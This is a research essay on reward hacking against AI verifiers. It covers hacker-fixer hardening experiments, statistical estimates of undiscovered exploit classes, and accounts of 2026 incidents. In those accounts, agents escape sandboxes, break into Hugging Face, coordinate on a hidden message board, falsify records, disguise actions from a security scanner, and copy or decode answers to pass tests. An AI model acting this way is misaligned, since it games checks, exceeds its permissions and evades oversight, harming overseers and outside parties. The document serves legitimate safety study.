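Results on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks were more modest, even with an AI model as the solver. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attack success rate fell from 39% to 17% without hints, but only from 50% to 39% when it was given eight published strategies as hints. The share of honest attempts that passed also dropped, from 76% to 65%. On one task, the fixer added a check that blocked faked results but also rejected honest programs that had changed the formula they were optimizing.

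Repairs can make a verifier easier to attack. In a version of the experiment where the hacker could not read the source, the success rate of the published strategies rose from 43% to 51% after the repairs, not counting honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues suggest that this hacker never tried attacks of that kind, so the fixer did not block them and added new machinery that they could use.

Some flaws can't be fixed by changing the test script. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. From inside the container, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

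### Separate grading and stricter checks on repairs

In many terminal tasks, the tests run in the container the agent has just used, so the agent can leave behind altered programs for the tests to run. Zeng and colleagues moved grading to a fresh sandbox. Their system first runs the reference solution in a throwaway container and makes a list of expected outputs based on the files that solution changes. When it grades an agent's work, it copies only the listed files into the sandbox. The first list is deliberately broad, and the fixer can shorten it.

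They also replaced the single honest attempt with three checks on every repair:

- An AI reviewer rejects patches that remove real checks or change what the task requires.
- The system replays a collection of known honest solutions, all of which must still pass.
- A solver that has seen neither the reference solution nor the verifier attempts the task from scratch.

The last check catches problems that replay misses. On an image-classification task, one patch passed all 11 replays, but its list left out a file that a new honest solution needed. That solution failed, and the fixer put the file back.

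Rajan's results show why a repair needs this kind of test. When an AI model wrote new tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of those that gave a clear result failed on the developers' own correct fix. In one run, an AI judge reported that the new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but when Rajan ran the tests, only one was repaired.

On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Luna ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair on each of 102 tasks. Three stronger models then made three attempts per task under each of four conditions: working honestly, attacking without hints, attacking with eight published strategies, and attacking after reading the verifier's source code and the list of files it receives. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded before and after hardening.

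| Model | Attack without hints | Attack with published strategies | Attack after reading the verifier | Honest work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 88.2% → 2.3% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 95.4% → 5.2% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 23.2% → 1.0% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

Honest success fell much less than in the first Terminal-Bench experiment. The three checks account for much of the difference, since Claude Opus 5's honest success rate fell to 71.2% without them.

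After hardening, the published strategies worked less often than attacks without hints. Most of these strategies replace or intercept programs that the verifier runs, and separate grading keeps the altered programs out of the sandbox. For Claude Opus 5, separate grading alone cut the strategies' success rate from 95.4% to 18.3%. A low success rate for published strategies may therefore only mean that they are out of date.

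Separation hardly affected attackers that could read the verifier. Claude Opus 5 still succeeded in 96.1% of these attempts after separation, and the rounds of attack and repair lowered that to 63.1%. Even then, at least one of its three attempts succeeded on 71.6% of the tasks, and training gives a model far more than three attempts at a task.

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether repeated repair is better than one thorough repair, a question similar to the one the Qwen Team's experiment left open. In the one-repair version, the hacker collected up to 15 successful attacks on each task, and the fixer then made a single repair that had to pass the same checks. Claude Opus 5 with the source code succeeded in 83.3% of attempts against that version, compared with 63.1% against the full loop. This favors repeated repair, although the full loop also used more computing, costing about $1.45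 per task compared with $0.24 for the single repair.

### Can a weaker model protect against a stronger one?

Both teams conclude that a weaker model can repair verifiers against attacks by a stronger one. This matters because developers have to build a verifier before they have the model that will train on it. The best evidence is that Claude Opus 5's attack success rate without hints fell from 69.9% to 12.1% on verifiers repaired by GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model.

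Separation produced more than half of that fall, from 69.9% to 30.1%, and its effect doesn't depend on how clever the hacker is. The loop produced the rest, but only because Luna could read the verifier. When Zeng and colleagues removed that access, Claude Opus 5's success rate ended at 25.8%, barely lower than with separation alone.

The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that a weaker model that can read the verifier can substantially reduce attacks by a stronger model that can't. When the stronger model can read it too, between 40% and 63% of its attacks still succeed, depending on the model. Similarly, on the 53 KernelBench tasks that Zeng and colleagues hardened, attackers that couldn't read the verifier succeeded in less than 2% of attempts, compared with 44% to 81% for attackers that could. The 0% success rate that Zhong and colleagues reported for KernelBench came only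 from attackers that couldn't read the verifier, and they did not test it against stronger attackers that could.

Zhong and colleagues defend this choice by pointing out that an agent in training or evaluation normally sees only the task. That is reasonable, but agents sometimes gain access to the verifier as well. Bercovich and colleagues classified 529 of the 3,632 hacks in Terminal Wrench as cases where the agent read the verifier's source or an answer key, although it had been given neither. The grading code of many benchmarks is also public, so a model may have seen it in training.

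More rounds help. Claude Opus 5's success rate with the source fell from 96.1% to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen. The gains were shrinking, with no sign that the rate was heading toward zero. The tests also compare models available at the same time, but a verifier hardened today may face a much larger gap in ability.

Zhong and colleagues suggest using a hacker of the same generation as the model being trained, because similar models are likely to think of similar exploits. A developer who follows this advice must repeat the process for each new model. Their paper therefore supports the Qwen Team's view that verifiers need regular rebuilding, at least for this kind of task.

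### From possible exploits to likely ones

An attack success rate measures how often a model succeeds when it tries to cheat. In ordinary training, nobody tells the model to cheat, and an exploit that the verifier always accepts does no harm if the model never tries it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* therefore combines two measurements taken before training, how often an AI judge accepts each kind of empty answer and how often the untrained model produces it. Even an exploit that the judge accepts only occasionally can spread if the model already produces it often.

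Rajan looked for wrong answers that models had submitted without being told to cheat. One open coding agent had been trained on 5,016 recorded solutions, all of which had passed their tests. Rajan selected 873 whose code differed from the correct fix and compared the two versions. AI reviewers judged 60 of the 873 (6.9%) to be wrong. One solution detected the random numbers used in the tests and returned answers from a table the model had written. Others were probably mistakes rather than cheating.

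The share was lower on current benchmarks. Rajan examined 1,344 passing submissions by leading models to DeepSWE, another set of programming tasks, and confirmed that 12 (0.9%) were wrong. This is a minimum, because a submission counted only if three AI reviews agreed that it was wrong. Models can evidently submit wrong answers far less often than a determined attacker succeeds, but researchers need the attack to find out what a model could learn to do if training rewarded it.

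### What "no exploit found" means

When a loop stops because the hacker has failed, it shows that one attacker, with a given level of access and number of attempts, found no exploit that the judge recognised. Changing any of these conditions can reverse the result. Zeng and colleagues call such a verifier "robust" but warn that this is an empirical stopping point and not a security guarantee.

In one of Zhong and colleagues' KernelBench experiments, the outcome depended on the attacker and what it could access. The hacker couldn't read the source, and the fixers didn't share repairs. The loop classified the verifier as robust after two rounds, but Gemini 3.1 Pro could still carry out 52% of the published attacks, and Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 61% of its attacks without hints, the same rate as before any repair.

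Both loops can stop after three failed attacks, so they can miss exploits that more attempts would find. An attacker that succeeds in half of its independent attempts will still fail three times in a row one time in eight. In one of Zeng and colleagues' KernelBench tasks, the loop made five repairs and stopped when the next three attacks failed. Claude Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the calculation to the computer's main processor while the verifier timed only the work on the graphics processor.

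Even a capable attacker can miss flaws it isn't looking for. Rajan tested Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks ask for scientific results such as fitted parameters. An AI agent had up to an hour per task to study the grader and try at least three families of attack. None of its attacks succeeded on the 61 tasks that finished.

Rajan then took the correct outputs for 40 of the tasks, corrupted them in simple ways, such as rescaling them or adding noise, and submitted them to the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One passed a map whose values were all 34% too high, and another accepted a table missing the locations it was supposed to report. The attacking agent had finished four of these five tasks and scored zero on each. The agent was looking for a shortcut to a passing answer, whereas the corrupted outputs tested how wrong an answer could be and still pass.

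The DeepSWE results give similar reason for caution. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had found exploits on 9 of 112 tasks, and Rajan excluded the already repaired tasks before examining the leading models' submissions. The 12 wrong answers therefore came from tasks where the attack had found no exploit. Repeating the same attack would give a better estimate of what that attacker can find, but estimating how many kinds of exploit remain undiscovered requires further assumptions.

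## Estimating how many kinds of exploit remain undiscovered

A hacker-fixer loop stops after three failed attacks, but that number isn't based on anything about the verifier. Software testers face the same problem. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose main product, a fuzzer, helps certify the security of medical devices. A fuzzer sends another program huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for faults. The certification scheme doesn't specify how much fuzzing is enough, so individual researchers decide from experience when to stop.

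Fuzzing also has the best-developed method for estimating what a search has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts it from ecology. An ecologist who traps insects in a rain forest never catches every species, but the catch still provides evidence about the missing ones. Most of that evidence comes from species caught only once or twice, because they show how hard rare species are to catch. Böhme treats each input as an insect and the path it takes through the program as its species. In reward hacking, each exploit would be an insect and its exploit class would be its species.

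### Classes seen only once

Suppose auditors have collected $n$ exploits and want to know the chance that the next one belongs to a new class. They can take each exploit in turn and pretend that it arrived last. It would have been new at that point only if no other exploit in the collection shared its class. If $f_1$ classes contain exactly one exploit, this is true of $f_1$ of the $n$ exploits, so

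$$\text{chance that the next exploit is of a new class} \approx \frac{f_1}{n} .$$

This is the Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War.

In an invented example, auditors sort 400 exploits into 30 classes. Six classes contain one exploit each, and three contain two. The chance that the next exploit belongs to a new class is about 6/400, or 1.5%, so the auditors can expect a new class after about 67 more exploits. The estimate is rough because only six classes were seen once. A standard approximation gives a 95% range from about 0% to 3.2%.

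The number of unseen classes is harder to estimate, because a chance of 1.5% could come from one class or from a hundred much rarer ones. The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower estimate known as Chao1. Let $\lambda_i$ be the number of times that class $i$ should appear in a collection of this size. For rare classes, the expected numbers of classes seen zero times, once and twice are then

$$F_0=\sum_i e^{-\lambda_i},\qquad F_1=\sum_i \lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i},\qquad F_2=\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_i^2 e^{-\lambda_i}.$$

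The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $F_1^2 \le F_0 \cdot 2F_2$, so the expected number of unseen classes is at least $F_1^2/(2F_2)$. Auditors can estimate this bound from their own counts as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of classes seen twice. The expected number equals the bound if all classes are equally common and is higher when some are much rarer than others.

In the example, Chao1 gives 6²/(2 × 3), or 6 unseen classes. Böhme's formula for extending a search predicts that another 400 exploits would reveal about four of them. But Chao1 is very sensitive to small counts. If the next exploit belonged to one of the three classes seen twice, only two would remain, and the estimate would rise from 6 to 9 even though the auditors had found no new class.

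### How the estimates performed in fuzzing

Böhme ran a popular fuzzer, AFL, on the image library libjpeg-turbo for a week. After 12 hours, it had tried 63.6 million inputs and seen 447 paths exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. At the fuzzer's speed, the expected wait for a new path was roughly a minute and a half. After 24 hours, it had risen to 15 minutes.

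Judging only by the time since the last discovery would have led to the opposite conclusion. The search found its latest new path 18 minutes before the 12-hour mark and 31 seconds before the 24-hour mark. A short run of failures is also a poor guide to how much a search has missed.

Estimates of the total number of paths were less stable. Shortly before the six-hour mark, the number of known paths seemed to be leveling off at about 3,000, but then the fuzzer suddenly found many more. At 12 hours, the Chao1 estimate of the total was about 6,400. By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths and the estimate had settled at 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore probably too high, even though Chao1 is supposed to estimate a lower bound.

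AFL can cause such jumps because it keeps inputs that reach new code and builds further inputs from them. Some programs also require a "magic number", such as the identifier at the start of an image file, and a fuzzer that produces it by chance suddenly reaches a large part of the program. Estimates made before then can't account for the paths in that part.

Böhme also tested the method on six programs, with ten runs of 100 hours on each. For all six, the average estimate of the total at 48 hours was within 10% of the estimate at 100 hours, which Böhme used because the true total was unknown. This test therefore shows whether the estimates stabilize, not whether they are accurate. Longer runs on libxml2, a program for reading structured documents, provide better evidence. After 100 hours, the fuzzer had found an average of 7,656 paths, an estimated 66% of the total. The average rose to 10,846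 when Böhme extended the runs to 800 hours, which confirmed that many paths had still been undiscovered at 100 hours.

### When one run reveals many new things

The plain estimate assumes that each find belongs to one class. But a fuzzer's input can execute thousands of pieces of code, and reaching one piece often means reaching the next. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows how badly this can distort the estimate with an invented example, in which 99 runs stay in one part of a program and the 100th enters a part where execution paths are about 1,000 steps long. The number of pieces of code seen exactly once rises from 4 to 1,021. The plain estimate divides that number by the 100 runs and gives 10.21, which is too large to be a probability.

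That figure estimates how many new pieces of code the next run will reach on average. A tester usually wants to know the chance that the run will reach anything new. Lee and Böhme therefore count the runs that reached at least one piece of code that no other run reached. The example has three such runs, so the estimate is 3/100, or 0.03.

They compared the two methods on eight real programs, with 20 runs of each. The median error of the corrected estimate was about a fifth of the plain one's, and a tester using it to decide when to stop would have wasted about a seventh as much time. For the database program SQLite, the chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 10,000 after about five and a half hours. The corrected estimate reached that level 20 minutes later, but the plain estimate still hadn't after 24 hours.

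The correction helped much less when runs were short and covered little code. The corrected figure also still estimates the chance of reaching new code, which is much higher than the chance of finding a new bug because most new code contains no bug. On four programs with known bugs, the estimate was roughly 40 to 350 times the chance of finding a new bug, which makes it a safe overestimate but not a very informative one.

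Estimates for reward hacking need the same correction, because an agent can use several exploits in one run. Bercovich and colleagues, for example, gave each recorded hack one or more category labels. Suppose the earlier example had 400 runs instead of 400 exploits, and four of the six classes seen once appeared in the same run. Only three runs would contain a class seen nowhere else, so the estimated chance that the next run reveals a new class would be 0.75% instead of 1.5%. If every run contained only one exploit, the two methods would give the same estimate.

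### Two reviewers and the overlap between their lists

Capture-recapture estimates the size of a population from the overlap between two searches. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains it with frogs. A biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go. A week later the biologist catches 62 frogs, six of them marked. The marked share of the second catch should match the marked share of the whole pond, so there are about 41 × 62/6, or 424 frogs. A correction for small samples lowers this to 377.

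The method for estimating the number of frogs can also be used for loopholes in a verifier. Suppose two reviewers search the same verifier without sharing notes. One finds 20 loopholes, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's loopholes, which suggests that they found about half of all loopholes. Since they found 15, there should be about 30 in total. The reviewers found 25 different loopholes between them, so about five remain undiscovered. The small-sample correction lowers that estimate to between four and five.

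The calculation allows one reviewer to be better than the other, but it assumes that all loopholes are equally easy to find and that whether one reviewer finds a loophole doesn't predict whether the other does. In practice, some loopholes are easier to find, and both reviewers will tend to find those. Their lists then overlap too much, and the estimate of the total is too low. If the verifier had another 100 loopholes that neither reviewer could recognize, both lists would be unchanged and the estimate would still be five.

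Software engineers have tried to reduce this problem since the 1990s. Geer reports that Vander Wiel and Votta, who simulated reviews of software designs in 1993, recommended grouping faults by difficulty and estimating each group separately. Geer suggests having at least three independent teams attack the same software. A third team's findings allow some checks on whether the first two teams' findings overlap more than they should.

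The software must also stay the same. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which a security team finds flaws, leaves them unfixed and waits to see whether the testing team finds them too. This can estimate how many flaws remain in a program that doesn't change, but the estimate may have little value if developers change the code quickly and keep adding flaws.

### What training does to the estimate

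No published work appears to apply Good-Turing, Chao1 or capture-recapture to reward hacks, so any conclusion about reward hacks is an inference from fuzzing and ecology. The closest recent use is probably in *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026), which compares such estimators on a problem about unseen meanings. Fuzzing the verifiers used in reinforcement learning, the subject of a 2026 paper by Jaideep Ray, would be a natural place to try them.

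These estimates assume that every exploit comes from the same source and that each class has a fixed probability. Reinforcement learning breaks that assumption because it makes rewarded behavior more common. Suppose the verifier in the example rejects all 30 known classes and accepts every unseen one. Unseen classes make up 1.5% of exploits at the start. If training doubles the ratio of unseen to known exploits six times, they will make up about half. The 1.5% estimate was correct for the model that produced the 400 exploits, but it doesn't hold after this training.

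In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, researchers taught a small Qwen model to give 14 kinds of empty answer at controlled rates, then used reinforcement learning to train it against AI judges that accepted some of them. An exploit took hold in 12 of the main runs. In all 12, the first exploit was the kind of answer with the highest product of its frequency before reinforcement learning and the judge's acceptance rate. The acceptance rate alone identified the first exploit in only six.

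That product predicted the first exploit but not the later ones. In four runs, the more frequent of two planted answers won at first. By the end of three of those runs, the other answer, which the judge accepted more often, had replaced it. At the start, the product for this second answer had been below the level needed for any exploit to take hold in the main runs.

Before the researchers intervened, only 19 of the model's 174,760 answers fell into any of the 14 groups. With only 19 exploits, each class seen exactly once adds about five percentage points to the Good-Turing estimate. Developers could collect more exploits by telling the model to cheat, but a model told to cheat is a different source, as EleutherAI found with Qwen 3 32B.

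Fuzzing researchers have tried to correct their estimates for a source that changes. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators on a fuzzer that learns from its discoveries. Two overestimated the chance of reaching new code by a factor of more than 30 on average, and the third underestimated it by a factor of more than 2,000. Fuzzing has clear records of every input and far more data than any audit of exploits, so a simple correction seems unlikely to work for a model in training.

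### What repairs do to the estimate

Böhme warns that the method does not apply to tools designed to make every input take a new path. Such a tool never finds the same class twice, so repeats can't be used to estimate what remains undiscovered.

A hacker-fixer loop has the same effect. If it makes ten repairs and each blocks a different class of exploit, the record contains ten exploits in ten classes. Good-Turing then gives a 100% chance that the next exploit will be new, however many loopholes remain. To get a usable estimate, developers would have to collect many successful attacks before repairing anything. Zeng and colleagues did this in the one-repair version of their experiment, but a single repair protected the verifier less well than repeated repair.

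Ecologists use another method when they don't return the animals they catch. Geer describes two hunts of equal length that remove 78 frogs and then 57. If each hunt catches the same share of the frogs present, removing 78 frogs lowered the next catch by 21, so that share is 21/78, or about 27%, and the pond held about 290 frogs at the start. Developers could similarly compare how many loopholes they remove in successive rounds of equal effort. Geer adds that if the number doesn't fall, flaws may be too dense for removing them to make much difference.

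But this method assumes that fixing one exploit doesn't create new ones. Repairs to verifiers sometimes do. In an experiment by Zhong and colleagues, published attacks succeeded more often after the fixer had added new code. Blocking one exploit can also lead a model in training to another. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* repeated two runs with a rule that blocked the exploit that had taken hold. A different exploit took hold in each, after a delay of only 10 steps in one and 20 in the other.

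### Shared blind spots and the choice of classes

Developers will probably use AI models as reviewers, and two models can miss the same things even if different companies made them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks. Similarity in the raw text of the models' responses helped predict which ones would fail together, even after controlling for ability and for similarity in meaning. Two models whose answers differ in content may therefore still not give independent reviews. The benchmarks did not involve searching for loopholes, though, so they don't show how often two reviewers would miss the same ones.

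Attackers with the same kind of access can also miss the same exploits. The KernelBench exploit that never appeared in 49 attempts without the source code would be missing from every list made by attackers who couldn't read that code, so comparing their lists wouldn't reveal that it exists.

How auditors divide exploits into classes can matter even more. The table shows three ways of sorting the same 400 invented exploits.

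| How auditors sort the exploits | Classes | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next is new | Unseen classes (Chao1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classes | 30 | 6 | 3 | 1.5% | 6 |
| Six rare classes merged into larger ones | 24 | 0 | 3 | 0% | 0 |
| Large classes split more finely | 80 | 40 | 10 | 10% | 80 |

Bercovich and colleagues sorted their 3,632 exploits into broad categories. The largest has 2,243 examples, and even the one for presenting an exploit as legitimate behavior has 38. If every category has at least two examples, the Good-Turing estimate is zero. That would mean only that the next exploit will probably fit one of these broad descriptions, though it could still need a repair that nobody has written.

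A fuzzer avoids much of this difficulty because software identifies each input's path automatically. People are less consistent. In a study Böhme cites, even experts were right only 60% of the time when asked whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, recommends keeping reward-hacking mechanisms separate instead of combining them into one rate, and stating the unit of analysis and the rule for what counts as an exploit. Developers who want to estimate unseen classes should fix both the unit and the rule before they start counting. One sensible rule would put two exploits in the same class if a single repair would stop both.

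Mistakes about individual exploits also have an unusually large effect on these estimates, because an honest run that auditors mislabel as a new exploit becomes a class seen once. If three of the six classes seen once in the example turned out to be honest work, the Good-Turing estimate would fall by half and the Chao1 estimate would fall from 6 to 1.5. Reviewing those six exploits a second time takes little work.

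### An estimate for one model and one verifier

Given these objections, the Good-Turing estimate is useful only under fixed conditions. A developer can collect exploits over a short period from one saved version of a model, keeping the verifier, tasks, instructions and tools the same. The estimate then gives the chance that the next exploit found under those conditions will belong to a new class. Kaur (2026) similarly argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the measured rate of harmful output depends on the model, how testers try to produce the harm and the rule for scoring it, so changing the test can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

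The exploits also have to come from a random sample of the model's work. If developers count only those that a monitor flagged, they will estimate the chance that the next *flagged* exploit is new, and classes that the monitor never flags won't affect the estimate. Developers therefore need to audit unflagged work too. This takes a lot of work, because a model that cheats in 1% of attempts has to make about 40,000 attempts to produce 400 exploits.

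Developers could repeat the estimate for each new checkpoint or after each repair, restarting the count each time. If the estimate rose from 1.5% to 10% under the same sorting rules, that would be good evidence that their list of exploits was becoming outdated. The rise would justify more auditing before training continued, though it wouldn't identify the missing classes.

A low estimate is less trustworthy. If no class appears exactly once, the formula gives zero, which no finite search can justify. Lee and Böhme avoid this by treating the number of such classes as one, which would give 0.25% for 400 exploits. Even that figure covers only exploits the auditors can recognize.

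How much a fruitless search proves depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Kaur calculates that if a test produces harm 90% of the time from a high-risk model and 10% of the time from an acceptable one, a run that doesn't produce harm shifts the odds ninefold toward the acceptable model. If the rates are 90% and 85%, the same result shifts the odds only 1.5-fold. Developers could measure how well their own search works by planting loopholes from a class they had kept off the searchers' list and counting how many the searchers find.

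None of this supports an estimate of how many kinds of exploit exist for future models. A later model may have abilities that make a group of new exploits possible at once, much as an input with the right magic number can reach a new part of a program.

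## Exploits of kinds nobody had listed: the incidents of 2026

The exploits that surprised developers in 2026 were new to different degrees. Some were new instances of a known class, such as copying a published fix from a place nobody had thought to block. Others were a new class of exploit inside the task environment, in which an agent used only the access its developers had given it, but in a way no list described. In July, agents got past the assumed boundary to systems their developers believed they couldn't reach. A monitor's recall on known classes gives some idea of how well it will catch new instances of them, but hardly any idea of how well it will catch the other two kinds.

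### Old shortcuts by new routes

SWE-Bench Pro's tests check only the finished code, so they passed the copied repairs that Jain found in the audit published in June. Sometimes an agent looked for a published repair because of a clue in its environment. In a task based on a 2019 bug in the data tool jq, the agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the copy of jq on its computer already included the fix. When the bug didn't appear, the agent inferred that somebody had already fixed it and went looking for the solution.

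These kinds of exploit were already known. Jain cites work from 2024 and 2025 on answers leaking through public sources. The SWE-bench maintainers had already removed later changes from the stored histories, but Cursor was using older copies of the tasks.

Models' reliance on the shortcut changed. Closing off the history and most of the internet lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on SWE-bench Multilingual by less than 1 point, but lowered Opus 4.8's by 3.8 to 9.1 points, depending on its reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points.

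Closing one route to a solution often leaves others open. *Maco-RL* (2026), a training report from November, describes models that recovered working code from the stored history, leftover build files and a second copy of the source code elsewhere on the computer. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) blocked the network in all its runs, so agents could search only the local machine. The Maco-RL cases suggest that an agent can still find working code there.

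The Qwen Team saw a more persistent form of this exploit while training its coding model Qwen3-Coder-Next. The tests again checked only the finished code, and the team had removed later changes and the links to GitHub from each project. Late in training, agents began trying to reconnect to GitHub. When the team blocked certain GitHub actions, Rogero reports, the agents tried other commands. The team couldn't practically cut off the network completely, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. It instead blocked commands that looked like attempts to fetch the project, and its manual checks then found almost no copying.

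The agents were still copying a published answer, so this was a new instance of an old exploit. Under the stricter rule of one repair per class, it counts as a new class because the earlier repair did not stop it.

### Working out which test it was

BrowseComp is a benchmark that asks agents to find obscure facts on the web. Its verifier compares the agent's final answer with a stored one, so it accepts a correct answer whether the agent researched it or took it from the answer key. In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encoded answers online and decoded them. Rogero reports two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

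This was a new class of exploit inside the task environment. The agent had permission to browse the web, where the answers were available in encoded form. Encoding stops people and search engines from finding the answers by accident, but it is weak protection against an agent that knows what it is looking for and can write a program to decode it.

The unintended solutions barely changed the BrowseComp score. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that an improved detection system flagged 11 of them in a multi-agent run. When the company blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the model still solved eight, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the best single-agent run, the improved system found three cases that the original had missed. Poolside discovered its exploit because a score jumped by 20%, but a developer watching BrowseComp scores would have seen nothing unusual.

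### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests hacking ability with 898 tasks. In each one, the agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the tasks in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without internet access. The verifier checked only whether the agent had submitted the right flag.

In July 2026, agents in this evaluation got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI attributes most of the activity to a research model it never intended to release, and some to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents that should have been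 isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

It began with tasks that many of the agents couldn't solve. For 198 of the 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. At least some were impossible, which ExploitGym's creators had not intended.

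Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without exploiting the programs. Submitting one would have been enough to pass. But some agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. They looked for ways to make a stolen flag appear legitimate or to tamper with the scoring. They attacked Hugging Face as part of this search, hoping that records of other ExploitGym runs stored there would show how the scorer worked.

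Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were motivated more by understanding the scorer than by stealing answers. OpenAI calls looking up solutions a primary motive, although it also describes the agents' reasoning about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues' conclusion fits the evidence better, since many of the agents already had their flag and were confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

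The attack didn't raise the agents' scores, because the check they were trying to beat didn't exist in OpenAI's version. Generating the flag was the exploit that would have satisfied the real verifier, and it is a fairly ordinary way to get an answer without doing the task. Nobody could have predicted the agents' other actions by studying the real verifier for weaknesses, because the agents were responding to a verifier they had imagined.

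Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90% soon joined it anyway. A few agents elsewhere in the records refused.

The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered results in about 7% of roughly 1,300 transcripts, and as far as they could tell, the alterations were all small tests. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters because auditors normally assume that transcripts are accurate.

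### What OpenAI noticed late

OpenAI's technical report describes several earlier signs of trouble:

| Date | What staff or monitoring tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders handling July's outage did not know the significance of the messages |
| June 27 | Agents scanning the internal network during an ExploitGym run | Staff on call advised that the run could continue |
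| July 5 | An outage, and signs that agents had taken control of a shared software service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the evaluations two days later |
| July 19 | Unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the runs and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

By July 19, the main attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days, and Hugging Face had already disclosed it publicly.

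Training had meanwhile rewarded similar behavior. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later reviewed the records and found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

Monitors that read the agents' reasoning were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors' recall for its own review, so a test on the same incident can't measure how well a monitor would catch behavior that nobody had yet described.

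The investigators also relied on AI models to read the transcripts, because there was too much text for three people. Fortune (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that this analysis was often wrong or missing key details, and suggests that monitoring written reasoning may therefore be a weak defense. That inference goes too far, because explaining how hundreds of agents influenced one another is much harder than noticing that one of them is breaking into another company.

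### Failures that earlier evaluations had missed

On July 20, the day OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a statement about another internal model. This model could work for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI reported that limited internal use had revealed "novel failures" that its existing evaluations had not caught. The company paused access to the model.

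In one case, the model was trying to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the public benchmark's instructions were to post them on GitHub, which the model's sandbox blocked. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a way around the sandbox and posted the results on GitHub. The results were genuine, so a verifier that checked only the results would have had no reason to reject them.

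In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the computers that ran an evaluation. A security scanner blocked the first attempt, so the model disguised what the scanner was looking for. OpenAI points out that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the whole sequence. Its new monitor therefore follows the entire session and can pause it.

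OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. Turning failures into tests adds them to the list of known exploits but doesn't measure how many exploits are still unlisted.

### Could anyone have foreseen them?

One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack surprised even someone who studies such risks. OpenAI describes a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that drew agents away from their goals. The agents also used previously unreported software flaws. Someone listing exploits for a hacking benchmark would probably not have thought to include hundreds of agents breaking into another company to find out how the test was scored.

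But there had been plenty of warning about the general behavior. Rogero cites a METR report covering February and March in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its runs on an early version of one set of tasks, sometimes through elaborate attempts to steal the grading criteria. The Qwen Team had seen agents look for a way around each new block. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some of their tasks might be impossible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs, or failed to act on them, while its agents were escaping their test environments.

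Nobody could have written a rule for the exact route the agents took. But it was foreseeable that persistent agents with impossible tasks would attack whatever seemed to stand between them and a passing score, and that was reason enough to remove the impossible tasks, isolate the agents better or stop the runs in June. It is therefore easier to argue that OpenAI could have prevented the July attack than that it could have listed the exploit in advance.

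Statistics would have helped less, because a Good-Turing estimate assumes that the source of exploits stays the same. But the research model kept training while agents were learning to use the message board.

### Measuring how little reasoning is enough

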